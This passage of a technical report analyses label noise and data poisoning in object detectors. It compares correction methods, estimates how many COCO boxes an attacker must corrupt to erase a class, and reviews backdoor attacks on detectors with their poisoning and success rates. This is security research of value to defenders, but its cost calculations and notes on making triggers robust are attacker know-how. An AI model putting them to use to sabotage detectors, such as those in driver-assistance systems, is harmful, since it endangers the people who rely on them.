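The last column was calculated for this report. On KITTI, the detector clearly outperformed OWLv2, which scored 32.3, but stayed far below the score reached with true labels. The filter discards suspicious positives but can't add objects that OWLv2 missed. Some of the gain may come from longer training, since the co-teaching runs lasted 300 passes through the data and the ordinary runs lasted 200.

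Li and colleagues correct labels instead of discarding them. Their detector has two classification heads, which start from different random weights. The method first moves each box toward a position where the two heads agree on the class and both see an object, and it deletes the box if both are over 90 percent sure that it covers background. It then averages the two heads' predictions with the original label:

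ȳ = (p₁ + p₂ + y) / 3

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two heads' predicted class probabilities, and y is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the others. A final step sharpens the result by giving the leading class more weight. If a bus is labeled "truck" and these are the only two candidate classes, "bus" takes the lead once the heads' average probability for it exceeds 0.75. If both heads give it 0.9, the new label is 73 percent "bus" and 27 percent "truck" (both calculated here).

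| Noise on Pascal VOC, mAP at IoU 0.5 | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | Li and colleagues' correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 78.3 | 80.1 |
| 40% wrong classes | 69.3 | 74.1 | 77.7 |
| Boxes off by up to 40% | 59.3 | 60.6 | 71.9 |
| Both | 50.0 | 55.8 | 69.1 |

Co-teaching recovers about half of the loss from wrong classes but only 7 percent of the loss from box noise (calculated here). It works by finding clean examples, and there are hardly any when every box is misplaced. Correction doesn't need clean examples, and it recovers about two thirds of the loss when both errors are present. Most of this improvement came from correcting labels with the predictions of a single head, which alone brought the score to 65.3. The rest came from adding the second head and the first box-moving step. The whole method lengthens training by about 24 percent.

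Its advantage also shrinks on machine-made labels. Li and colleagues trained a detector on a tenth of COCO and had it label about 123,000 other images. Ordinary training on those labels gave an mAP of 41.5 percent at IoU 0.5, co-teaching gave 41.4 and their correction method gave 46.5. A detector trained on COCO's own labels reached 54.5.

Methods designed for one error type can make a detector worse when the training data contains several. OA-MIL had recovered 61 percent of the loss from badly shifted boxes, but in Ryoo and colleagues' combined test it lowered Faster R-CNN's score at every noise rate, including from 26.6 to 24.7 at 20 percent of each error type. An extra box has no object around it for OA-MIL to find, and if a bus is labeled "truck", the method searches for the most truck-like view of the bus. Chan and colleagues also found OA-MIL ineffective against missing and extra boxes.

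SoftTeacher did better, although it was designed for datasets in which only some images have labels. It uses one network to label objects for another to learn from, and these labels can replace missing boxes. SoftTeacher added 0.3 points at 5 percent of each error type and 2.4 at 20 percent, where it recovered 22 percent of the loss (calculated here). This approach depends on the labeling network, and *Active Label Cleaning for Reliable Detection of Electron Dense Deposits* warns that corrections based mainly on one model's predictions become unreliable when heavy noise has damaged that model.

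In the same test, changing the detector helped more than using SoftTeacher. At 20 percent of each error type, Faster R-CNN scored 29.0 when trained with SoftTeacher and 34.8 when trained ordinarily with a ConvNeXt backbone. DINO scored 36.5.

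## Choosing which boxes to corrupt

Random errors affect every class, but an attacker can concentrate errors on one. There is a simple argument that corrupting less than 1 percent of the boxes may then be enough to make a detector miss objects of that class. Experiments on classifiers support this argument fairly well, but experiments on detectors support it only indirectly.

### The price of random damage

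Borji (2022), in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, puts COCO's 2017 training set at 118,287 images and about 860,000 boxes. Roughly 10,000 of these mark crowds, which leaves 849,949 boxes around single objects. A noise rate of 20 percent therefore corrupts about 170,000 boxes. Dividing that number by the points that Ryoo and colleagues' Faster R-CNN lost on the COCO average (IoU 0.5 to 0.95) gives a price per point, calculated here:

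| Error type, at 20% | Points lost | Boxes corrupted per point |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class label | 2.4 | 71,000 |
| Shifted box | 2.0 | 85,000 |
| Missing box | 1.3 | 131,000 |
| Extra box | 0.9 | 189,000 |
| All four together | 10.8 | 63,000 |

These figures are averages, and the first errors can do more harm than later ones. The first 5 percent of wrong class labels lowered mAP by 0.9 points, or about one point per 47,000 boxes. An attacker who corrupts boxes at random still has to alter tens of thousands of them to lower mAP by one point.

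### Majorities within a group

The share of wrong labels within a subpopulation, a group of training examples with a recognizable feature in common, matters more than the total number of wrong labels. If most of the bears in a detector's training images are labeled "dog", it will label a new bear "dog" too, however many cars and chairs are labeled correctly, because it can't tell the new bear from the mislabeled ones.

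Suppose a training set has N boxes, a subpopulation holds a share g of them, and a wrong label takes over once it covers a share t of the subpopulation. Random errors reach every group equally, so they have to cover the share t of the whole dataset:

boxes needed at random = t × N

boxes needed by choice = t × g × N

To corrupt a given share of one class's boxes, errors placed at random across the dataset must hit 1/g times as many boxes as errors aimed at that class, where g is the class's share of all boxes. For a class with 1 percent of the boxes, that is 100 times as many. Corrupting half the boxes of such a class in COCO would take about 425,000 random errors, or about 4,250 chosen ones.

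This assumes that the random errors all give the class the same wrong label. If they are instead symmetric flips among 80 classes, the correct label stays the most common one until 98.75 percent of the labels are wrong. An attacker who always uses the same wrong class needs to corrupt only half of the labels, so the ratio rises from 100 to nearly 200 (calculated here).

Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, tested the idea behind this argument on image classifiers. They changed 20 percent of the labels in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When they spread the wrong labels at random, the network still classified almost 100 percent of the test images correctly. They also tried concentrating the errors in groups of similar images, giving every image in a group the same wrong label, which they compare to an annotator labeling every poodle as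 a cat. Accuracy then fell to about 80 percent, because the network learned the wrong label wherever most similar images had it.

They also found that a network's output scores roughly match the mix of labels on similar training images. With 30 percent uniform noise and ten classes, their formula gives the correct class a score of about 0.73 and every other class about 0.03.

However, corrupting enough boxes to take over the label may not lower AP. If 60 percent of the bears are labeled "dog", an idealized detector reports a clear bear as a dog, but its "bear" score of 0.4 may still be higher than that of anything that isn't a bear. AP for bears then doesn't fall. The same can happen with missing boxes. In *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection*, deleting 30 percent of the boxes in every class of Pascal VOC lowered the detector's scores but largely preserved their ranking. An attacker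 who wants a class's AP near zero may therefore have to corrupt almost all of its boxes, which would raise t to nearly 1 but leave the ratio unchanged.

### Two examples from COCO

Some COCO classes have far more boxes than others. The counts below come from the 2017 training annotations, excluding crowd annotations, and the last two columns were calculated for this report.

| Class | Boxes | Share of all boxes | Ratio of random to chosen errors |
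|---|---|---|---|
| Hair drier | 198 | 0.02% | 4,293 |
| Bear | 1,294 | 0.15% | 657 |
| Stop sign | 1,983 | 0.23% | 429 |
| Bus | 6,061 | 0.71% | 140 |
| Car | 43,533 | 5.1% | 20 |
| Person | 257,253 | 30% | 3 |

An attacker has to delete 1,294 boxes to remove every label for bears. A detector trained from scratch on the remaining labels would learn to treat the bears in its training images as background. Choosing which boxes to delete gives little advantage for common classes, since erasing "person" takes more than a quarter of a million deletions.

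The second example is an attack on mAP as a whole. The 40 rarest classes, from hair driers up to buses, together have 152,862 boxes, or 18 percent of the total. They are half of the 80 classes, so they carry half the weight in mAP. If they score as well as the common classes on average, deleting all their boxes would lower Ryoo and colleagues' clean score of 37.4 by about 18.7 points. Deleting 20 percent of all boxes at random lowered it by 1.3 points. The targeted attack would delete about 8,200 boxes per point lost, one-sixteenth as many as random deletion (calculated here).

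The assumption about equal scores is reasonable. *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories* (2018) found no correlation between a class's AP and its number of labeled objects. Some rare classes are easy to detect and some common ones are hard.

### One class hardly changes the average

Losing one of 80 classes barely changes the main score, mAP. If the detector had an AP of 40 for bears and now finds none, mAP falls by 40/80, or 0.5 points. Mislabeling 5 percent of the boxes at random lowers mAP by more than that. Someone who looks only at mAP could mistake the drop for normal variation between training runs.

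In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) makes the same point about classifiers that recognize vehicles by sound. Overall accuracy can't fall by more than the attacked class's share of the test examples. Trucks made up 2.7 percent of the recordings, so misclassifying every truck would lower accuracy by at most 2.7 points. mAP can fall by at most the class's AP divided by the number of classes, regardless of how many examples the class has. Losing a rare class is therefore easier to see in mAP than in accuracy, while losing a very common one is harder to see. On COCO, a detector that stopped finding people would lose at most 1.25 points of mAP, although people account for 30 percent of the boxes.

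Per-class results reveal the attack immediately, because AP for bears drops from 40 to about 0. In *AutoDetect*, a study of military object detection, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) expect thorough testing to catch any attack that makes a detector fail on a whole class without a trigger. They concentrate instead on attacks that use a visible patch.

This protection depends on the test labels. If the attacker has also removed the bear boxes from the test set, the evaluation can't count the bears the detector misses.

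Per-class results also won't reveal an attack on a group smaller than a class. Suppose the attacker targets one distinctive kind of bus that makes up 5 percent of all buses, or about 300 boxes. If the detector misses all of these and performs as before on the rest, AP for buses falls from 40 to 38 and mAP falls by 0.025 points (calculated here). Detecting the attack would require test images sorted by type of bus. But a smaller group is harder to attack, because the detector still trains on correct labels for all the other buses, which look much the same.

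### Detectors that lose the labels for some classes

No published experiment seems to have deleted or mislabeled one class's boxes at several rates and measured how well the detector then found that class. The closest evidence comes from incremental learning, where researchers try to teach a detector new classes without labeling the old ones again.

As a baseline, Feng and Wang (2021), in *Response-based Distillation for Incremental Object Detection*, trained a one-stage detector on the first 40 COCO classes and then continued training with labels for only the other 40. Its AP over all 80 classes, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, was 17.8 percent, or 22.6 percent when they reversed the order of the two halves. A detector trained on all the labels together reached 40.2 percent.

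The two low scores add up to 40.4, almost exactly the score of the fully trained detector. That is the expected result if each detector learned the newly labeled half of the classes normally and stopped detecting the other half entirely. This explanation is this report's inference, since the results aren't split by class.

*Modeling Missing Annotations for Incremental Learning in Object Detection* (Cermelli, Geraci and colleagues, 2022) attributes part of the loss to missing boxes, since objects of the old classes still appear, unlabeled, in the new training images. Ordinary forgetting also contributes, because the detector no longer sees any correct example of the old classes. An attacker who deletes a whole class causes both problems, so the experiment is relevant even if it doesn't separate them, but it involves far more deletion than an attack on one class would.

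A smaller change left some of what the detector had learned intact. In *Two-Level Residual Distillation based Triple Network for Incremental Object Detection* (2020), a detector trained on 19 Pascal VOC classes continued training with labels for only one new class, TV monitors. Its mAP over all 20 classes was 28.49 percent (Pascal VOC normally uses an IoU threshold of 0.5). Even a perfect score on TV monitors would contribute only 5 points, so the 19 old classes must have kept an average AP of at least 24.7 percent (calculated here). One plausible reason is that relatively few of the new training images contained unlabeled objects from the old classes, which the detector would have been trained to treat as background.

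Feng and Wang kept a copy of the old detector and trained the new one to reproduce its most reliable predictions. This raised the score from 17.8 to 36.9, recovering 85 percent of the loss (calculated here). An organization that still has a detector from before its labels were corrupted could use it in a similar way, or compare it with the new one class by class.

### Poisoned groups in classifiers

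Researchers have tested the subpopulation argument much more directly on classifiers, which label a whole image or text without locating anything in it. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) sorted CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, into 100 groups of images that a neural network represented similarly. They added wrongly labeled images from one group to a training set of 25,000 and measured accuracy on new images from that group.

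The table shows the average for the five worst-affected groups, using a large network pretrained on other photographs. The second column was calculated for this report.

| Wrong labels added per original image in the group | Wrong share of the group's labels | Accuracy lost on the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 29 points |
| 1 | 50% | 62 points |
| 2 | 67% | 63 points |

These groups had about 180 images each, so at the middle setting the attacker enlarged the training set by only about 0.7 percent (also calculated here). Accuracy on everything outside the group fell by 1.3 points.

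For comparison, *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection* (2021) reports that an attacker had to flip more than 40 percent of all training labels to defeat a classifier that separates real faces from fake ones. With two classes, the majority argument predicts a limit of 50 percent for flips spread over the whole dataset. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the gap between 0.7 percent and 40 percent fits the ratio.

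However, Jagielski and colleagues' results don't show a sharp switch at one half. The groups had already lost 29 points of accuracy when a third of their labels were wrong, and they kept some accuracy when two thirds were. These are the five worst cases out of 100. Many groups were harder to attack, and none fell to zero accuracy even at the highest setting.

Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, prove the majority argument for an idealized classifier that makes one decision per group. To minimize training errors, it must choose each group's most common label, so flipping more than half of a group's labels changes its answer for the whole group. They also ran 1,626 experiments on real networks, with groups defined by descriptions such as hair color in photographs or the topic of an internet comment.

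Accuracy on the smallest groups fell by an average of only 4 points in the comments and 9 in the photographs, even with most of their labels flipped. With two thirds of the labels flipped, a group of 5,541 comments lost 79 points, while a group of 314 lost an average of 48 across four language models. This matters for the 1/g ratio, which predicts the greatest savings for the smallest groups. If a network doesn't learn to distinguish a tiny group, wrong labels on its members have little effect on how it classifies new members.

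Group size doesn't fully explain susceptibility to poisoning, though. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) found large differences between groups in census data, even with the strongest known attacks. Gupta and colleagues note that these differences did not correlate with group size.

Larger networks were more vulnerable in Gupta and colleagues' tests, probably because they can learn a separate rule for a small group. The group of 314 comments lost 2 points with the smallest language model and 82 with a larger one. If detectors behave the same way, newer and larger ones may be easier to attack through a narrow group, though nobody seems to have tested this.

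Dahme reports the most extreme result, on recordings of traffic. Relabeling 48 trucks as cars, about 26 percent of the trucks in the training set, made the classifier identify 95.7 percent of test trucks as cars. Cars made up 84 percent of the recordings, so the classifier may have classified any unclear recording as a car.

The result needs caution because the numbers don't fit together well. Losing nearly all the trucks should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points (calculated here), but accuracy stayed at 87.6 percent. The original classifier may have recognized few trucks. The strongest attack also supposedly flipped 192 labels in a class that had only about 182 training examples. Dahme acknowledges that the small class partly explains the high success rate.

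An attacker can also target a single physical object. In *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) made nearly invisible changes to the pixels of training images but left the labels correct, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. An earlier method of this kind worked mainly when the object was photographed from an angle the attacker had prepared for. Their improved version succeeded in 54.92 percent of tests with different backgrounds and lighting, compared with 0 percent without poisoning. The models attacked were also classifiers, and the attack relied on optimizing the images rather than outnumbering correct labels.

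### Where the ratio shrinks

Classes share features, so an attacked class is rarely separate from the others. Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels in one cluster of artificial data points. A simple model hardly changed, because neighboring clusters with correct labels held its decision boundary in place, but a more flexible network bent its boundary around the poisoned cluster.

In a two-stage detector, this protection would be strongest in the first stage, which ignores class names. If an attacker deletes the boxes for all 6,061 buses in COCO and the first stage can't distinguish buses from the 9,970 trucks, only 38 percent of the combined group lacks a label (calculated here). The first stage would probably still propose buses as objects. The second stage would have no correct examples of buses, but it might report some of them as trucks. For a car that only needs to avoid large vehicles,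 mistaking a bus for a truck is much less serious than missing it, although AP for buses would be near zero in both cases.

Pretraining may also help, depending on how much of the network later training changes. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a face classifier pretrained on ordinary photographs, using one wrong label for every correct one. Accuracy on the five worst-hit groups fell by 38.5 points when training could adjust the whole network, but by 13.2 when it could adjust only the last layer. This protection has limits, since Feng and Wang's detector apparently lost the old classes even though it had already learned them from correct labels. Developers usually adjust most of a detector during training, so it may lose the ability to detect objects it learned earlier.

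The damage also depends on what the attacker knows about the target network. When Jagielski and colleagues chose their CIFAR-10 groups with a different network from the one they attacked, the average loss in the five worst-hit groups fell from 61.6 to 15.7 points at the middle setting. This is less of an obstacle to an attack on a whole class, because the class names in the annotation file already identify the group.

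Concentrated errors are also easier to find when a check targets the affected group. A random check of 1,000 objects would find about 200 errors if 20 percent of the boxes were missing, but only one or two if every bear box had been deleted (calculated here). Counting the boxes in each class would reveal that deletion, and if half the bears were mislabeled instead, checking 20 of them would reveal the problem. Jagielski and colleagues suggest testing on a varied and carefully labeled set of examples, although this requires some idea of which groups an attacker might choose.

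The most important unknown is the detector's tipping share, t, which probably depends on the type of error, how distinctive the class is, and whether the attacker wants to lower the class's AP or only push its scores below a fixed threshold. To measure t, someone would need to corrupt one class at several rates, with repeated runs, and report both that class's AP and its scores. Until then, 1/g is best read as an upper estimate of how much an attacker reduces the number of boxes they need to corrupt by choosing a class. The COCO counts are best read as the number of boxes that would be enough if the detector had no other way to learn about the class.

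## Corrupted boxes tied to a trigger

If an attacker mislabels half the bears in a dataset, the correct labels on the other half counteract the wrong ones. A backdoor attack avoids this conflict. The attacker picks a recognizable pattern, called the trigger, and corrupts only the boxes of objects that appear with it. A detector trained on these images works normally when the trigger is absent and makes the mistake the attacker chose when it is present.

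Studies of these attacks report a poisoning rate, usually the share of training images the attacker altered, and an attack success rate, the share of triggered test cases in which the detector does what the attacker wanted.

### Why a trigger changes the count

When false labels are tied to a trigger, almost no correctly labeled examples contain that trigger. If no clean image shows a person with a checkered square on them, every such example comes from the attacker, so the false labels are in the majority however few there are. The attacker only needs enough of them for the detector to learn to respond to the square.

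The model from the section on missing boxes shows why training favors learning the trigger. Suppose 1 percent of the people in a dataset have lost their boxes. If they look like everyone else, the best a detector can do is give every clearly visible person a score of 0.99, which leaves a loss of 4.6 on each unlabeled one. But if the unlabeled people all carry a checkered square, the detector can score people with the square near 0 and everyone else near 1, and the loss falls to almost zero (calculated here).

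Accuracy on ordinary images barely drops for the same reason. Once the detector has learned the rule, the corrupted labels no longer conflict with the correct ones.

### An attack for each type of error

Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, turned three of the four error types into attacks, using a small checkered pattern as the trigger. (They are not the Chan and colleagues who built the fault-injection tool.) Deleting the boxes of people who carry the trigger makes the detector miss such people. Adding a "person" box around a trigger makes the detector report people who aren't there. Relabeling other objects as "person" makes the detector misclassify them as people. The regional version of this last attack affects objects that carry a trigger, and the global version affects every object in an image with one trigger in its corner. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a defense,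 still sorts attacks into disappearance, generation and misclassification.

*Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) extends disappearance attacks to objects of any class. The attack sets the labeled boxes of objects carrying the trigger to zero width and height, which amounts to removing the boxes.

*ShrinkBox* (Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses misplaced boxes, the fourth error type. A driver-assistance system that has only a camera can estimate a car's distance from the size of its box. The attack makes the training boxes slightly too small for cars that carry the trigger. The detector learns to draw small boxes around these cars, so the system overestimates their distance.

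Two later attacks use triggers that don't look suspicious. *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) used an arrangement of objects, a person under an umbrella, and changed only the labels, either deleting the person's box or relabeling the person "stop sign". *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) used an ordinary mug photographed from several angles.

The table gives each attack's results. Clean mAP is the score on test images without a trigger.

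| Attack | Data and detector | Poisoning rate | Success rate | Clean mAP before and after | IoU for mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDet, phantom people | COCO, Faster R-CNN | 10% of images | 95% | After: 38.6 | 0.5 |
| BadDet, disappearance | COCO, Faster R-CNN | 20% of images | 80% | After: 36.9 | 0.5 |
| BadDet, regional misclassification | COCO, Faster R-CNN | 30% of images | 63% | After: 36.1 | 0.5 |
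| Luo and colleagues, disappearance | COCO, Faster R-CNN | 5% of boxes | Not reported | 37.4, 36.9 | 0.5 to 0.95 |
| ShrinkBox, smaller boxes | KITTI, YOLOv9m | 4% of suitable cars | 96.4% | 65.8, almost unchanged | 0.5 to 0.95 |
| CIS-BA, misclassification | COCO, YOLOv3 | 1.5% of images | 99.7% | 53.7, 53.2 | 0.5 to 0.95 |
| CIS-BA, disappearance | COCO, YOLOv3 | 1.5% of images | 99.7% | 53.7, 53.5 | 0.5 to 0.95 |
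| DETOUR, global misclassification | COCO, DETR | 30% of images | 84.7% | 72.2, 70.2 | 0.5 |
| DETOUR, disappearance | COCO, DETR | 70% of images | 97.7% | 72.2, 71.1 | 0.5 |

Chan, Dong and colleagues found that accuracy on clean images fell by less than 10 percent throughout. The easiest attack was making the detector report people who weren't there, which succeeded 95 to 98 percent of the time across two detectors and two datasets, because the detector only has to learn what the trigger looks like. Making a person disappear requires the detector to learn that the trigger cancels a person's features, and this attack succeeded 55 to 80 percent of the time.

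Later training on correct labels doesn't necessarily undo the damage. After retraining on clean Pascal VOC images, detectors first trained on corrupted COCO boxes still detected phantom people on more than 92 percent of triggers. Triggers still made objects disappear in 51 to 63 percent of cases, but regional misclassification fell to about 18 percent. Clean images contain no triggers, so training on them doesn't directly correct the detector's learned response to a trigger.

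### How far to trust the success rates

Luo and colleagues measured the attack's success by mAP (IoU 0.5 to 0.95) on test images in which every object carried the trigger. For Faster R-CNN, it was 35.2 with clean training and 10.6 after the attack. mAP falls when a detector misses objects, but also when it reports an object twice or misplaces its box, so the drop alone doesn't show how many objects disappeared.

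In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) retested the attack on COCO and counted the objects that vanished. Faster R-CNN's mAP on triggered images dropped to 3.75, yet it missed only 44 percent of the objects. Many of the other errors were duplicate detections and stray boxes near the target. FCOS missed 29 percent of the objects and DINO 98 percent. Faster R-CNN also lost much more clean accuracy than in the original test, with its clean mAP falling from 37.0 to 20.4. Dunnett and colleagues give the original poisoning rate as 25 percent, not 5, which may explain part of the difference.

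Misclassification attacks have a similar problem, because they often add the wrong class without removing the correct one. In the retest of BadDet's regional attack, all three detectors reported the attacker's class on more than 99 percent of triggered objects, but they still reported the correct class on 45 to 76 percent of them. A car that brakes for anything labeled "person" would still brake for a person labeled both "person" and "stop sign".

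Dunnett and colleagues conclude that corrupting the data alone does not reliably make objects disappear, and that it achieves clean misclassification only in some detectors. Their attack also changes the training loss, so the attacker must control training. With half the images poisoned, it made 97 to 98 percent of triggered objects disappear in all three detectors.

Zhao and colleagues made people disappear nearly every time by corrupting only labels, which seems to contradict this, but their task was narrower. The detector had to miss only people, in one kind of scene, and they tested it on nine phone videos with a few people and umbrellas. Neighboring video frames are nearly identical, so thousands of frames amount to far fewer independent tests. When the umbrella's position varied, the attack still succeeded 95 to 98 percent of the time on average. It also activated by mistake in 0.5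 to 3.9 percent of frames where the arrangement didn't meet the trigger's definition.

### Success at different rates

Shahzad and colleagues trained six detectors at nine poisoning rates each. Each rate is a share of the 14,800 cars they considered suitable. The 6,699 training images contain 35,450 labeled objects in total. The box counts and shares in this table were calculated for this report.

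| Share of suitable cars | Boxes altered | Share of all boxes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 148 | 0.42% | 31% (YOLOv10n), 63% (YOLOv9t), 87% (YOLOv10m) |
| 2% | 296 | 0.83% | 82% (YOLOv9t), 88% (YOLOv9s), 92% (YOLOv9m) |
| 4% | 592 | 1.7% | 96% (YOLOv9m) |
| 50% | 7,400 | 21% | 97% (YOLOv9m) |

The attack's success rate rises steeply over the first few hundred corrupted boxes and then levels off. For YOLOv9m, increasing the number of boxes from 592 to 7,400 adds less than one percentage point. The medium-sized detectors (m) learned the trigger from fewer examples than the smallest ones (n and t). Gupta and colleagues' experiments on poisoned groups likewise found that larger classifiers needed fewer examples than smaller ones.

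The attacked detector's mAP was almost the same with and without the trigger because Shahzad and colleagues scored the triggered images against the shrunken boxes. A detector that shrinks its boxes exactly as the attacker intended therefore gets a perfect score. But the scores matched closely only at rates of 5 percent or higher. At 1 percent, the three YOLOv9 detectors' AP for cars was 7 to 15 points lower on triggered images.

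The attack aims to make each car seem 5 meters farther away by shrinking its box. If distance is inversely proportional to box height, the shrunken box would have an IoU with the true box of 0.44 for a car at 10 meters, 0.64 at 20 meters and 0.83 at 50 meters (calculated here). Most of these boxes would still count as correct at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but the average error in estimated distance rose from about 1.6 meters to at least 5 in detectors where the attack had a success rate of 95 percent or more.

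Zhao and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate, using YOLOv3 and one of their videos. The attack's success at getting people misclassified rose with the rate and leveled off above 0.9 percent. Chan, Dong and colleagues provide a rougher comparison on Pascal VOC, where their disappearance attack succeeded on 67 percent of people with 20 percent of images poisoned, and on 37 percent of sheep with 1 percent poisoned.

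Not every attack follows these curves. When Dunnett and colleagues raised the poisoning rate for the untargeted disappearance attack, the attack succeeded more often, but accuracy on clean images fell sharply. Under BadDet's misclassification attack, only DINO and YOLOv5 largely stopped predicting the correct class, and only when more than half the images were poisoned.

### From images to boxes

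COCO averages 7.2 boxes per image, so altering one box in 0.9 percent of its images corrupts about 1,065 boxes, or 0.125 percent of the total. However, CIS-BA altered more than one box per image. Its 1,779 poisoned images contain 3,645 person-umbrella pairs, an average of about two per image. At that average, poisoning 0.9 percent of the images corrupts about 2,200 boxes, or 0.26 percent.

The next table converts the published rates in the same way. All the counts and shares are this report's own calculations, which assume that the poisoned images are otherwise typical of COCO.

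| Attack on COCO | Published rate | Boxes altered | Share of all boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIS-BA, where success levels off | 0.9% of images | About 2,200 | 0.26% |
| CIS-BA, main experiment | 1.5% of images | Up to 3,645 | 0.43% |
| BadDet, phantom people | 10% of images | 11,800 | 1.4% |
| Luo and colleagues | 5% of boxes | 42,500 | 5% |
| BadDet, both misclassification attacks | 30% of images | 178,000 | 21% |

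BadDet's misclassification attacks relabel every non-person object in an affected image as "person", the target class, so altering 30 percent of images corrupts 21 percent of boxes. Adding phantom people creates only one false box per affected image, which amounts to 1.4 percent of boxes.

### Beside random errors at the same rate

The results for missing boxes are the most comparable, because Ryoo et al. and Luo et al. both trained Faster R-CNN on COCO, started from the same clean score, and corrupted 5 percent of the boxes. The table gives mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

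| Training boxes | mAP on ordinary images | mAP on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 37.4 | 35.2 |
| 5% missing at random | 37.1 | Not tested |
| 5% missing with a trigger | 36.9 | 10.6 |

The two kinds of damage are almost indistinguishable on ordinary images, but the attack lowers the score by about 25 points on triggered ones. Some of that drop comes from duplicate and misplaced boxes rather than from objects disappearing, though there is no reason to expect a similar drop from random deletion.

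Random errors at CIS-BA's rates would not noticeably lower a detector's score. Flipping 5 percent of the class labels at random lowered the score of Ryoo and colleagues' detector by 0.9 points. If the loss is proportional at lower rates, flipping 0.26 percent would lower it by about 0.05 points and flipping 0.125 percent by about 0.02 (calculated here), far less than the usual difference between two training runs. When false labels were tied to a trigger, similar numbers of them were enough for the attack to work in most frames of the test video.

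Extra boxes also do more harm when they are tied to a trigger than when they are random. Adding random boxes at a 5 percent rate lowered the score of Ryoo and colleagues' detector by only 0.3 points. BadDet added less than a third as many boxes, tied them to a trigger, and made its detector report a person who wasn't there at 95 percent of the triggers.

### Why there is no exact ratio

It would be convenient to say that a trigger makes each corrupted box a certain number of times as harmful. But mAP loss and success rate describe different sets of objects. Clean mAP covers test images in which the trigger never appears, and the success rate covers only cases in which it does. To put them on one scale, one needs to know how often the trigger will appear in use:

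share of all objects affected = share of objects with the trigger × success rate

A trigger that works 95 percent of the time affects about 0.1 percent of all objects if it appears on one in 1,000, and 95 percent if it appears on every object. The attacker can influence the share of objects affected after training, so that share isn't a property of the corrupted dataset.

Dividing the attack's success rate by the loss in clean mAP gives absurd results. When CIS-BA made people disappear from YOLOv8's output, the success rate in the first six videos was 98.8 percent, and clean mAP averaged over COCO's IoU thresholds fell by 0.02 points. That is almost 5,000 percentage points of success per point of mAP lost. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, clean mAP rose by 0.09 points, so the ratio is negative (both ratios were calculated for this report).

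Success rates from different studies aren't directly comparable either. Shahzad and colleagues considered only cars for which the detector's box closely matched the shrunken one, and counted a success if the detected box's height was closer to the false height than to the true one. Zhao and colleagues counted video frames. BadDet's regional misclassification attack on Faster R-CNN, using COCO objects, succeeded in 63 percent of cases in the original test and 99 percent in the retest by Dunnett and colleagues, who left out objects too small to carry a visible trigger.

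The measurements support a looser comparison. An attacker who corrupts between a fraction of 1 percent and a few percent of the boxes can gain fairly reliable control over triggered objects in some detectors, while the same number of random errors lowers mAP by a few tenths of a point or less.

### What makes a trigger harder to learn

Objects in crowded images overlap, so a trigger on one object often also lies inside another object's box. If a person with a trigger stands in front of a car and only the person's box is missing, training treats one region containing the trigger as background and another as a car. Shin (2024), in *Mask-Based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection*, describes this contradiction and avoids it by also corrupting every box that overlaps an affected one. This corrupts more boxes, especially in crowded images. With this method and full control over training,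 the disappearance attack succeeded in more than 98 percent of cases on Pascal VOC, and clean mAP at IoU 0.5 fell by about one point.

A trigger also has to work at different sizes and positions. Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023) found in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* that fixed-size triggers were the main reason for low success outside the laboratory, because a trigger looks smaller from farther away. In DETOUR's experiments, a patch that always sat in the same corner during training worked in 94 percent of cases when it appeared there again, averaged over six attack goals. Averaged over positions across the whole image, it worked in 21 percent. Varying the trigger's place, size and viewing angle during training raised the whole-image average to 91 percent.

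Liu, Qiao and colleagues got this result with 30 to 70 percent of the images poisoned. They controlled the training and had little reason to poison fewer images, so their rates don't show how many examples a varied trigger needs. Dunnett and colleagues removed the boxes of triggered traffic signs and compared fixed trigger positions with random ones. With random positions, the attack's success rate fell from 65 to 17 percent for YOLOv5 and from 59 to 28 percent for FCOS. A varied trigger is evidently harder to learn from the same data, and an attacker would probably need more examples to make up for it, if more examples help at all.

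Zeng and colleagues found that defocus blur sharply reduced the success of a disappearance attack on a YOLO detector, while changes in contrast hardly affected the attack.

Most of these attacks alter images as well as labels. Someone who can edit only the annotation file can't add a checkered square to a photograph, and has to find a trigger that already occurs often enough in the images. CIS-BA uses people under umbrellas, so its examples are limited to those already in COCO. An attack called Align, by contrast, changes only the images. It places triggers in the background of training images and leaves every label correct, so counting false boxes would not reveal the attack. The detector learns to associate the trigger with the absence of an object. In the retest by Dunnett and colleagues, Align made 32 to 38 percent of triggered COCO objects disappear, and 55 to 80 percent when the training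 triggers varied in size.

### A share or a fixed number

Poisoning rates are given as a share of the data, but an attacker might instead need a certain number of poisoned examples, regardless of the dataset's size. The difference matters for large datasets, because about 1,065 poisoned images are 0.9 percent of COCO but would be only 0.09 percent of a dataset ten times its size.

The loss calculation from the beginning of this section suggests that the number of corrupted boxes matters more than their share of the dataset. Suppose 1,000 triggered people have no boxes. A detector that ignores the trigger has a total loss from the missing labels of about 3,250 in a dataset of 10,000 people, 5,600 in one of 100,000, and 7,900 in one of a million (calculated here). Adding correctly labeled people increases the benefit of learning the trigger, because each missing label contradicts a more confident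 prediction.

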